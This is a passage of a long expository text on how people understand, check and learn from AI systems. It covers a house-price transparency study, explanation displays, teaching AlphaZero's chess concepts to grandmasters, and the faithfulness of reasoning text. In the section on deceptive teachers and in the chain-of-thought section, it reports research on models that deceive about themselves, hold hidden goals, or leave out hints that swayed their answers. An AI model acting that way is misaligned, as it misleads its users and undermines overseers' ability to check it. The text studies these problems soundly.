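Participants' estimates for the ten ordinary apartments showed whether they followed good advice. The model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better by staying closer to its predictions. Those who saw the two-fact formula stayed no closer to the predictions than those with the hidden eight-fact model. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the second experiment found no such difference.

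Showing people the model's formula made them worse at correcting its large error on the three-bathroom apartment. All four groups with a model gave higher estimates than the group without one, and those who could see a formula stayed closest to the mistaken prediction. The evidence from the two-bathroom apartment is less clear. Seeing a formula did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction, though the paper reports that those who saw one ended up further from the real price.

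| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of a visible formula on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Estimates stayed closer to the mistaken prediction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, to match the rest of the country | Same as in experiment 1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference |
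| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a message about unusual layouts | Estimates stayed closer to the mistake without the message, with no significant difference when people saw it |

### Why it made mistakes harder to catch

People who couldn't see the model's formula did worse at forward simulation, and that mistake may partly explain why they made the better decision. They apparently assumed that the model would allow for a strange layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was. Their guess was still on the screen when they estimated the price, and it may have pulled their estimate down to a more sensible figure. People who could see the formula had correctly guessed that the prediction would be very high, which may have pulled their estimate up.

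This can't be the whole explanation, because the formula still did harm in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers also distracted people from the apartment itself. To test this, they showed half the participants a red message beside each unusual apartment, pointing out its odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These people moved further from the mistaken predictions, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The result fits the distraction explanation but doesn't prove it, since such a direct message might help people whatever caused their mistake.

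The message gives a specific warning, but the researchers knew which apartments were unusual because they had chosen them. A working system would have to detect such cases itself, and the researchers suggest training a second model to do so.

The third experiment suggests an even simpler remedy, which is to have people estimate all the prices before they see the model. When people did this, those with a visible formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as everyone else. The timing seems to matter. In a pilot, participants instead estimated each price just before they saw the model's prediction for that apartment. Those who could see the two-fact formula made first estimates closer to the model's predictions, probably because they had learned the values of a bathroom and a square foot from earlier screens.

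In a sense, participants had learned the formula without being taught it. This is useful for ordinary apartments, where the model is more accurate than the person. But someone who has adopted the model's rule can no longer give an independent second opinion like those that helped Allegheny County's screeners make up for understated scores.

The participants were not estate agents, and they received a flat payment with nothing extra for spotting a mistake. Those who could see the formula read a short explanation of it and had to answer one question about how many facts the model used. Nobody asked them to look for apartments that the formula would misprice. The experiments therefore tested a visible formula with very little teaching, and better teaching might have changed the result.

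### The case for simple models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a post-hoc explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, we could use the explanation instead. The person reading the explanation usually can't tell which cases it gets wrong.

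Rudin also disputes the common belief that a simple model must be less accurate, at least when the input is a table of meaningful facts. The apartment models illustrate her point, since adding six facts hardly improved the predictions. The four-fact alternative to COMPAS that Justice Abrahamson cited is another example. For photographs or free text, a formula that a clerk could follow is much harder to find.

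The apartment experiments show that an interpretable model does not necessarily improve its user's decisions. They don't show that a post-hoc explanation would do better, because the groups without a formula had no explanation. They also don't address reasons for wanting a formula other than helping its user, such as letting a legislature check that a sentencing formula does not use race.

Transparency helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues design their experiment. They could see from the formula that the model would overvalue additional bathrooms, so they designed apartments that it would misprice. They write that doing this with a complex model would have taken detailed analysis. Participants who saw the formula, however, were less able to correct the mistake. The researchers had time, knew about models and were looking for a flaw, whereas participants were looking at one apartment after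 another.

An employer could divide the work in the same way. Someone with training would study the formula before anyone used it and work out where it fails. The staff would then learn that it leaves out bedrooms, or see a reminder on the screen when this mattered. If the employer only put the formula on the screen, every member of staff would have to do that analysis during the working day.

### Reading explanations added afterwards

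When a model is too complex to show, many systems offer a post-hoc explanation, often as bars showing what counted for and against the output. Rawshan and colleagues followed their think-aloud study with a larger one, in which 335 online participants predicted a model's output for wines, people's incomes or types of forest. They practised on ten cases with feedback, then predicted new ones, some with the explanation on the screen and some without.

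| Correct predictions of the model's output | Incomes | Wines | Forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars for and against, on the screen | 85.8% | 83.8% | 94.7% |
| Same people, bars hidden | 79.7% | 66.7% | 56.6% |
| Bars for importance only, on the screen | 80.1% | 65.4% | 61.7% |
| Same people, bars hidden | 73.7% | 69.1% | 58.6% |
| People who never saw an explanation | 68.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |

People did well when they could see the bars for and against, since they could add them up. Without the bars, they did no better for forests than people who had never seen an explanation. The paper reports a general trend of lasting, significant learning, but its detailed comparisons clearly support this only for wines, and only for people who had trained with importance bars. Ten practice cases may be too few.

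Another 165 people, a third of everyone recruited, failed a short check on how to read the screen and so did not take the test. The scores in the table therefore come from people who already understood the display. Rawshan and colleagues also simulated different reasoning strategies on a computer to infer how each person had reached their answers. Among those who could see importance bars, 22% to 35% of sessions best matched a strategy that ignored the bars.

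Specialists can misread these displays too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools, one for post-hoc explanations and one for displaying an interpretable model, and then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Data scientists know far more about machine learning than a course would teach a loan officer, but they still needed to learn what these charts meant.

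Chen, Liao and colleagues found a similar problem with decisions in a smaller experiment, reported in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). They asked 26 people to think aloud while making predictions with AI help. Nearly three-quarters had used machine-learning tools often or considered themselves experts. Explanations that scored each fact did not improve their decisions and increased their over-reliance on the AI.

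The same people did better when the explanation consisted of two similar past cases, each with the model's prediction and the correct answer. The examples reduced over-reliance, and the people and the model together outperformed either alone. If the model had been wrong about a similar case, people had a direct reason to doubt its new prediction. The examples also interfered less with their own thinking about the case. The study had only 26 participants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Chen and colleagues also note that an earlier study, with other tasks and another kind of example, found that examples did worse than scores.

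### Models that name what they detect

Some designs make part of a complex model visible. A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether an input has certain features that people have names for, called concepts, and then bases its answer only on those estimates. For a photograph of skin, the concepts include "plaque" and "scale". Nobody can follow how the network detects a plaque, but a doctor can see whether the photograph shows one. She can also change a concept with a slider and see whether the diagnosis changes.

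Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave such a model to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs, and the model was right about seven of them. The participants were right 78% of the time on average. They always had both the model and its concepts, so we can't tell how much either helped.

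Seven of the participants used the sliders, making 93 changes, and only 14 of these changed the model's diagnosis. The changes generally left the concepts at least as accurate as before, but mostly did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate. The model apparently weighted the visible signs differently than the doctors expected, so a doctor could agree with every concept on the list and still predict the model's diagnosis incorrectly.

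In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Furby and colleagues counted a move as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide.

| Correct moves in blackjack | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
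| Suggestion and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Without any model, players chose the correct move 74.4% of the time. The paper's abstract says that concepts did not significantly increase accuracy, but the results section reports a significant improvement over suggestions alone (p = 0.042). That figure comes from a one-tailed test, which assumes that any effect will be an improvement. The more usual two-tailed test would give about 0.08, above the conventional limit of 0.05. The groups averaged only 13 people, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. The sliders brought no significant further gain.

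If concepts do help at blackjack, one reason may be that players can check them almost instantly. For example, a player who reads that their cards total 16 can add them up.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a general account of when explanations help. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against deferring to the system. Most explanations take too much effort to verify, so deferring is often the sensible choice. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by asking people to solve mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested route much easier to check. Explanations could save little effort when the maze was easy.

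We can put rough numbers on this for the loan officer. Let a be the share of cases in which the system is right, d the chance that a check reveals a mistake when there is one, and L the cost of an undetected mistake, in minutes of her time. If a check never leads her to reject right advice, it is worth making only when it takes less time than

(1 − a)dL.

Suppose the system is right in 90% of cases, a mistake creates an hour of extra work for her, and a check finds half of the mistakes. A check then saves her three minutes on average, so she should spend no more than that on it. If she needs twenty minutes to work out an application from the beginning and ten to check the explanation, the explanation halves her effort, but she will still accept the advice unchecked. If the bank replaces the system with one that is right in 98% of cases, the limit falls to 36 seconds. A more accurate model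 therefore needs an explanation that is quicker to check, or staff will reasonably stop checking. The bank may disagree with her choice, because a mistake can harm the bank or the applicant far more than it harms her.

This account also makes sense of the apartment experiments. Redoing the model's sum takes little effort, but it only confirms that the model applied its formula, and the formula was the problem. The red message made the relevant check easy, since people only had to compare two numbers already on the screen. But they were paid a flat amount, so even an easy check earned them nothing extra.

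Explanations of uncertainty could further reduce the work of checking by showing people which part of an answer is most likely to be wrong. One chapter of Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), concerns the sources of uncertainty in automated fact-checking. A journalist who sees a confidence figure of 60% knows to be careful. If she instead reads that two of the sources give different dates for an event, she knows what to look up. Such an explanation also has to be faithful, or she will spend her few minutes checking the wrong thing.

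### What the screen can show and what people must learn

A teacher can teach only what the model's design or supplier reveals. With the two-fact formula, she can truthfully tell a class that the model ignores bedrooms. If the score is hidden, she can pass on only what the supplier has disclosed or tests have shown. She can teach people to read a chart of post-hoc bars, but she can't promise that it matches the model. Before paying for a course, an employer should therefore obtain a list of the facts the model uses and the important ones it leaves out. It should also find out how often the model is right for types of case that staff can recognise.

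Even complete information about a model isn't enough for a person to detect its mistakes. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier theoretical argument that explanations based on scores for each fact show how the model decides, but not how anyone should decide. A person has to know both and compare them. The online workers could see exactly what the model added for a third bathroom, but they also needed to use knowledge of housing to judge what that bathroom was worth in a one-bedroom apartment.

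A lesson on the apartment model could combine the two in a few minutes. Learners would estimate some prices on their own, study the formula, and then describe an apartment that it would badly misprice. None of the four experiments included such an exercise, but it would be easy to add to the fourth, with one more group that takes the lesson, sees the formula and receives no message about unusual layouts. If this group corrected the model's mistakes as well as the people who saw the message, an employer could choose the lesson or the message, whichever was cheaper. If not, the message should stay on the screen even after everyone has taken the lesson.

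## Chess grandmasters learning concepts from AlphaZero

People who could see the apartment formula needed their own knowledge of housing to correct it. Chess players have little reason to correct the best chess programs, which have played better than any human since the 1990s, but may have a lot to learn from them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that people did not have, then tried to teach these ideas to four of the world's best players.

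### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win. The search uses these outputs to look ahead along many sequences of moves and replies. It ends with one preferred sequence and many rejected ones, and AlphaZero plays the first move of the preferred sequence.

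*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the network's internal numbers, even though it had never seen a human game. But the overlap with human concepts may be smaller in the later stages of a network's calculation. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that the early layers of a different chess network encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50% to 65% in its deeper layers.

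### A concept as a direction

Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a position into a list of numbers, called activations. The list for the nineteenth layer has 16,384 numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of all such lists. A direction is another list of the same length, whose numbers serve as weights. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, you multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results.

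The researchers did not decide in advance which concepts to look for. They took AlphaZero's preferred line from a position, and a rejected line from the same position, and looked for a direction that separates the two. In its simplest form, the calculation finds the v that makes

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

as small as possible, on the condition that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T.

- v is the concept, a list of d weights (v₁, v₂ and so on), where d is the number of activations in the layer.
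- z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line.
- z⁻ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the rejected line.
- T is the number of moves in the lines.
- The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

The condition requires the preferred line to score at least as high on the concept as the rejected one after every move. Keeping the sum of the weights small pushes most of them to zero, which leaves out irrelevant information.

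Suppose a layer had only three activations. After the first move, they are 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 3, 1 and 4 in the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 1, so they meet the condition. The weights (0, 1, 1) also meet it, with scores of 6 and 5, but the method favours the first set because its weights add up to 1 instead of 2. Weights that are all zero would also satisfy the formula as written, so a working version has to rule them out, for instance by requiring a minimum difference between the scores.

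When AlphaZero chooses a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later, which makes it harder for a meaningless direction to pass.

The inequalities show that a score was higher in the lines AlphaZero chose. They do not alone prove that the concept caused the choice, because something else could have caused both the higher score and the choice. A more direct test is to change the activations along v and see whether AlphaZero chooses a different move.

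### Selecting concepts worth teaching

This method produces many directions, most of which are useless for a lesson. Some represent ideas that every strong player knows, and others fit only the position they came from. Schut and colleagues narrowed the search from the start. They used positions where one version of AlphaZero and a somewhat stronger one disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve ideas AlphaZero learned late in training. They also focused on two late layers in which AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did.

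For each candidate concept, the researchers then looked for other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line scored higher than a rejected line at every step, using the same weights. These positions, which they call prototypes, work like puzzles in a chess book, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

The next filter tested whether another network could learn the concept from its prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could already play chess but chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to imitate the finished version on some prototypes and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For concepts that passed, 50 rounds of training on a small set of prototypes could bring the student to a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play.

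The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues extracted the main patterns of activation from AlphaZero's games and, separately, from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from AlphaZero's patterns than from the human ones, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, only 17 or 18 would survive both filters. A "novel" concept is therefore one that fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, though some player may still have had the idea.

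### Five hours of puzzles

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, 13 in total, and no two players shared a concept. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers had randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases. The players had two hours for each test phase and one hour for the learning phase, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper.

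Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. They received no explanation in words, only moves.

In one of the published puzzles, White must decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster moved it to e3, a natural developing move that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, where Black can drive it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then drops back to e3. The pawn's advance has weakened the area where Black's king will soon take shelter, so the detour helps White even though it looks like a waste of time.

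The weakness matters a few moves later. After some exchanges in the centre, White gives up the queen for only a knight and a bishop. Players usually count a queen as nine points and those two pieces together as six, so most would reject the trade. But the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, which gives White the better position, and White would be losing without that pawn there.

The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess, but according to Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero combined them in a surprising way. The players described the ideas as "clever" and "very interesting", but also "not natural", and one called a solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

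All four players did better on the second test.

| Puzzles solved | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| Grandmaster 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| Grandmaster 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| Grandmaster 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The paper reports the fourth player's gain as 6%, but the counts give nine percentage points. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

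### How much the scores prove

If we treat the study's four players as a sample of elite grandmasters, the average gain is 23 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 45. The paper makes the result look more precise by reporting an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, so the standard error must be at least about 0.3. The improvement is probably still more than luck, though the evidence is much weaker than the reported standard error suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

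A bigger problem is that there was no control group, so the players may have improved for reasons unrelated to the concepts. By the second test, they had spent three hours on this kind of puzzle and seen AlphaZero's solutions to a dozen or more. They could have learned to distrust the natural move and look for a strange one. In another published example, most players would continue an attack on the king, while AlphaZero withdraws its queen and moves its pieces to the other side of the board. Someone who had seen a few such solutions might start looking for quiet retreats in other puzzles.

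Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that world-class players are harder to influence this way because they already search for non-obvious ideas. Their argument is reasonable, though the same players missed three-quarters of these ideas on the first test, so a hint about what kind of move to look for could still have helped them.

The researchers did include a suitable comparison when they taught the student network. They trained one student on a concept's prototypes and another on random positions from AlphaZero's games, using AlphaZero's moves as the answers for both. The student trained on prototypes learned the concept faster. But it also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes taught it something general about playing like AlphaZero as well as the concept. The grandmasters' gains could also have come partly from learning to play more like AlphaZero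 in general.

A better design was possible even with only four players. Each player could take both tests on four concepts but study AlphaZero's lines for only two of them. A rise in scores on only the two studied concepts would mean the players had learned those concepts, while an equal rise on all four would mean they had learned something general or benefited from practice. Larger numbers of club players could take a similar test on easier concepts. Schut and colleagues chose elite players because they thought people need most of the existing human knowledge of chess before they can learn ideas beyond it, and they suggest that other learners may need a different teaching method.

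The study also did not measure whether the players won more games afterwards, or whether they still remembered the ideas a month later.

### Learning reasons or copying choices

The second test used new positions, so the players could not have succeeded by memorising moves. According to the 2023 version of the paper, a correct move with incorrect reasoning counted as a wrong answer, so copying a typical move was not enough either, and the scores reflect more than agreement with AlphaZero.

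The correct reasoning is harder to state, because AlphaZero supplied only moves and the researchers had to put the ideas into words themselves. They concede that it may not be clear what their two main examples of one concept have in common. When they compared this concept's weights with those of known chess concepts, they found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links only suggest what the concept means. A grandmaster may have understood the chess in each solution without grasping what connects the positions inside AlphaZero.

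Pairs of nearly identical positions could show whether a player understands the reason for a move or has only learned to look for surprising sacrifices. In the bishop puzzle, the queen sacrifice works with a pawn on h6 and loses without it. A player who understood this would recommend the sacrifice only in the first position and could point to the pawn, while one who was just looking for surprising sacrifices would tend to recommend it in both. If the researchers built many such pairs, they could ask players to predict AlphaZero's move in each position, say what made the difference, and then predict what would happen if that detail changed. Whoever marks the explanations should not know whether the player had already taken the lesson.

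Another test is whether a player can teach the idea to others. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes a suitable design, though for a much simpler task than chess. Some chains of participants begin with an AI system that uses a counterintuitive strategy, while others contain only people. Each participant chooses someone from the previous generation to learn from, and writes down their own strategy before and after learning. Researchers can then see whether people in the AI chains perform better and whether they can describe the strategy. A grandmaster who had understood one of AlphaZero's concepts should be able to write a lesson that helps other strong players solve puzzles based on it.

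AlphaZero is so much stronger than the grandmasters that learning to choose moves as it does will nearly always improve their play. Someone who uses AI at work, such as a loan officer, also needs to know when the system is wrong. The lessons built around one model's errors address this skill, which the grandmasters never had to practise.

### What professional Go players picked up

Players of the board game Go have learned from AI over a much longer period than the chess grandmasters did, and under less controlled conditions. In 2016, AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, defeated one of the world's best players, and professionals began to train with similar programs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues as evidence that human players have since improved by breaking away from traditional strategies.

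Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured what they call strategic tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when the unsettled parts of the board depend strongly on one another, so that one move can affect several fights at once. Professionals kept tension higher after 2016 than before, and closer to the level of a strong program. Their play did not become more like the programs' in simpler respects, such as the distance between consecutive moves, so they apparently did not just copy the programs' most visible habits.

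The data cannot fully support the paper's title, however. Tension began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Weaker Go programs existed by then, but other changes in the professional game could also have contributed. Higher tension doesn't necessarily mean better play, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games. Professionals make more mistakes as fights accumulate, so they may have learned to enter complicated positions without fully learning to handle them.

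### A model that teaches people about itself

The grandmasters could see AlphaZero's moves but could not ask it questions. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own move and see AlphaZero's reply, so they can find out why their move fails. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes that language models should teach people about the models themselves in conversation. Been Kim, the first author, also worked on the AlphaZero study.

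Kim and colleagues call this agentic interpretability and give it three features. The model offers help without waiting for the right question, teaches over many turns, and keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands to improve the user's mental model of the system. They contrast this with inspective interpretability, in which researchers open up a model and examine its parts without its help.

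One paper arguing for a research programme describes a hypothetical chess tutor that combines AlphaZero's knowledge with a language model. The tutor might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower manoeuvres. It would then introduce one new concept, name it, set puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone, and answer questions. The paper does not test whether people learn more this way.

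Kim and colleagues do propose ways to test it. In one, a form of forward simulation, the person predicts how a concept applies to new examples, and researchers compare those predictions with the model's answers. For example, a person who has discussed with a model what it counts as a good answer should be able to predict which new answers it will rate highly. When the model's answers can't be obtained, researchers could measure a practical result instead, such as whether a chess player's rating rises.

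A loan officer might benefit from this approach more than a grandmaster. A fixed course could not anticipate every misunderstanding, but if she asked the system why income counts for less than she expected, it could detect that she had confused income with savings.

### When the teacher is wrong

A model that teaches people about itself may mislead them, perhaps deliberately. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may not suit a model that deceives successfully. For high-stakes work, such as checking a model for hidden goals, they recommend methods that inspect the model directly. They also suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internal activations, which would make it harder for a deceptive model to keep its account consistent with what the researchers could see.

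An honest model can also mislead people, because it may not know how it works. Kim and colleagues compare such a model to a native speaker who speaks fluently but struggles to explain the grammar. They note that a model may not know that it handles very long texts badly. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the reasons a model gives may be unfaithful, and that asking it to describe its limitations may introduce new errors.

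Conversations also make the lesson hard to check. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* points out that the explanation depends on the path each conversation takes, so two loan officers might get different accounts of the same system. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model should write a summary at the end, which people could compare and criticise. Comparing the summaries would expose contradictions but not a mistake that appeared in all of them.

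One way to reduce the danger is to have the language model explain evidence that other tools produce. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat assistant that works this way. A user uploads a model and asks a question in ordinary language. The assistant passes the question to a specialised inspection tool, then presents the result as an interactive chart with an explanation. The assistant can still misdescribe the result, but the user can compare the description with the result itself.

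The grandmasters' lesson had a similar safeguard, because it taught from AlphaZero's actual moves. A conversational lesson could also use the system's actual outputs. Suppose an assistant tells the loan officer that the bank's system gives little weight to a recent change of job. She could predict the system's output for ten pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant recently changed jobs, and then run the system on them. If the outputs differ sharply within the pairs, the explanation was wrong. Someone other than the assistant should choose the applications, since a mistaken or deceptive assistant could easily pick ten pairs that fit its explanation.

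## Reading the reasoning text of language models

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in ordinary words and in an order that a loan officer can follow. She can read this explanation without a special assistant, a bar chart or a formula. If the text showed how the model reached its answer, she could understand each decision by reading it, and a course would only have to teach her to read carefully.

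In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning text presented it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are dangerous: 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. Barez and colleagues argue that the text can help people communicate with a model but is not enough to explain it.

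### How the text can differ from the calculation

One of their examples is a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically works out that the third side is 13 cm and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. If the question also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may copy 32 from that line into its last step without mentioning where the number came from. A reader would then think the model had added wrongly.

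The text can also contain a mistake that has no effect on the answer. In another case from Barez and colleagues, a model wrote that the third side was 16 cm, then used 13 cm in the final sum without correcting itself. The written steps give 33 cm, but the model got 30 cm. It must have reached the right number in a way the text doesn't show. One likely reason for such gaps is that a network carries out many calculations in parallel, while the text can only present one step after another.

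In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues measured how often reasoning text leaves out something that influenced the model's answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the answer. The reasoning text of Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases, and that of DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so length is not a sign that an explanation is complete.

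These two models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts. Depending on the model, the text acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the rate was only 53.9%. This is probably the kind of hint that office workers most often give unintentionally.

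The rates are rough because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. He also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A loan officer who sees the model mention a bad suggestion could wrongly conclude that it mentions every suggestion it follows.

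The reasoning text can still affect a model's answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted sentences into the reasoning of three models. The sentences steered the models away from something that normally appeared in over 99% of their answers. After the insertions, it appeared in fewer than 15% of the Qwen models' answers and in 26% to 44% of DeepSeek-R1's. But the text can influence the answer and still omit something else that influenced it more.

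OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users of their commercial models a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, and a summary can leave out an influence that the full text mentions. Final answers often omit such influences too. Young's keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed them. He suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but answers are also much shorter than the reasoning and leave out most of it.

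### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Even if a reasoning text omitted nothing, readers could still misjudge which parts of it affected the rest. Three researchers tested this in 2025 with texts that DeepSeek-R1 and another model, Qwen3-32B, had written while solving primary-school maths problems. They built each question in four steps:

1. They divided the reasoning text into sentences and chose one as the target.
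2. They deleted an earlier sentence and had the model write the target again, with its random variation switched off.
3. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new versions from 1 to 10. If they differed greatly, the deleted sentence counted as a cause of the target.
4. A participant saw the text up to the target and had to pick the cause from four earlier sentences. As a hint, the screen showed how the target would have begun without the cause.

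Eighty people, nearly all of them university graduates, answered 50 of these questions. On average they got 29% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a background in science or technology scored 28% and the others 30%. Those who had seen reasoning text before did no better, and using AI often or spending more time on a question made no difference.

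The average combines scores that differed greatly between models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts, clearly better than guessing, but only 20.9% on Qwen's, worse than guessing. Each model supplied only about 25 of the questions, so a few unusual questions could account for part of this gap.

Agreement among readers wasn't a reliable guide either. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and according to the body of the paper, that choice was correct on ten of them (40%). The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions, but the discrepancy hardly matters because ten out of 25 is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 61%.

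### Sentences that nobody would pick

One of the problems concerns Carla, who is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. When she is 40% of the way through, her computer restarts to install updates, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. The first attempt takes 40 minutes, the restart 20 and the second download 100, so the answer is 160 minutes.

Qwen's text starts with a restatement of the problem, a sentence about breaking it into parts, and a list of those parts. The target comes after the list and is a question about whether Carla loses the progress she has made. Most participants thought its cause was the sentence that mentions Carla having to restart from the beginning, which is a sensible choice because the target is about that restart. The correct answer was "First, let me break down the problem into parts."

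When the researchers deleted that sentence, the model restored the remark, writing "Let me break it down step by step", and started to calculate how much Carla had downloaded before the restart. The deleted sentence counted as a cause because the next sentence changed. But the model may still have asked about the lost progress a sentence later, and nothing in the excerpt suggests that its solution changed.

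In a second, stranger problem, about the price of 16 glasses, DeepSeek-R1 had already reached the correct total of $64 when it wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most participants attributed this doubt to an earlier calculation of the discount, but the cause was the opening remark, "Okay, let's see." Without that remark, the model would have gone straight on to state the total. The effect is real, because checking a result is part of how the model works, but no one could have found it by reasoning about the math problem alone.

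Other questions had answers that a careful reader could find. In a problem about sheep in three cities, the cause of the target sentence was "Seattle has 20 sheep", the only one of the four options that contained the number used in the target. Most participants instead chose a sentence comparing the number of sheep in Charleston and Seattle. Deleting that sentence made little difference because the text repeats the comparison just before the target. A teacher could explain in a minute that students should look for the option with a fact that the target uses and that the text has not just repeated.

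The test therefore doesn't separate changes in reasoning from changes in wording. Switching off random variation makes this worse. If the model is almost equally likely to continue with either of two sentences, deleting an unimportant word could switch it from one to the other, and the test would count that as much as a change in the argument. The researchers could instead let the model continue many times after each deletion, with its normal variation, and record how often the final answer changes. Readers might do better at identifying the sentences on which the answer depends.

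A loan officer would need a different test, because she wants to know whether the decision would change if the applicant earned more. It matters little to her whether the fifth sentence of the reasoning text produced the eighth. Researchers could show her the text for one application, change a single fact and ask her to predict the new decision. This forward simulation would test decision understanding much more directly.

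### Untrained readers and untrainable readers

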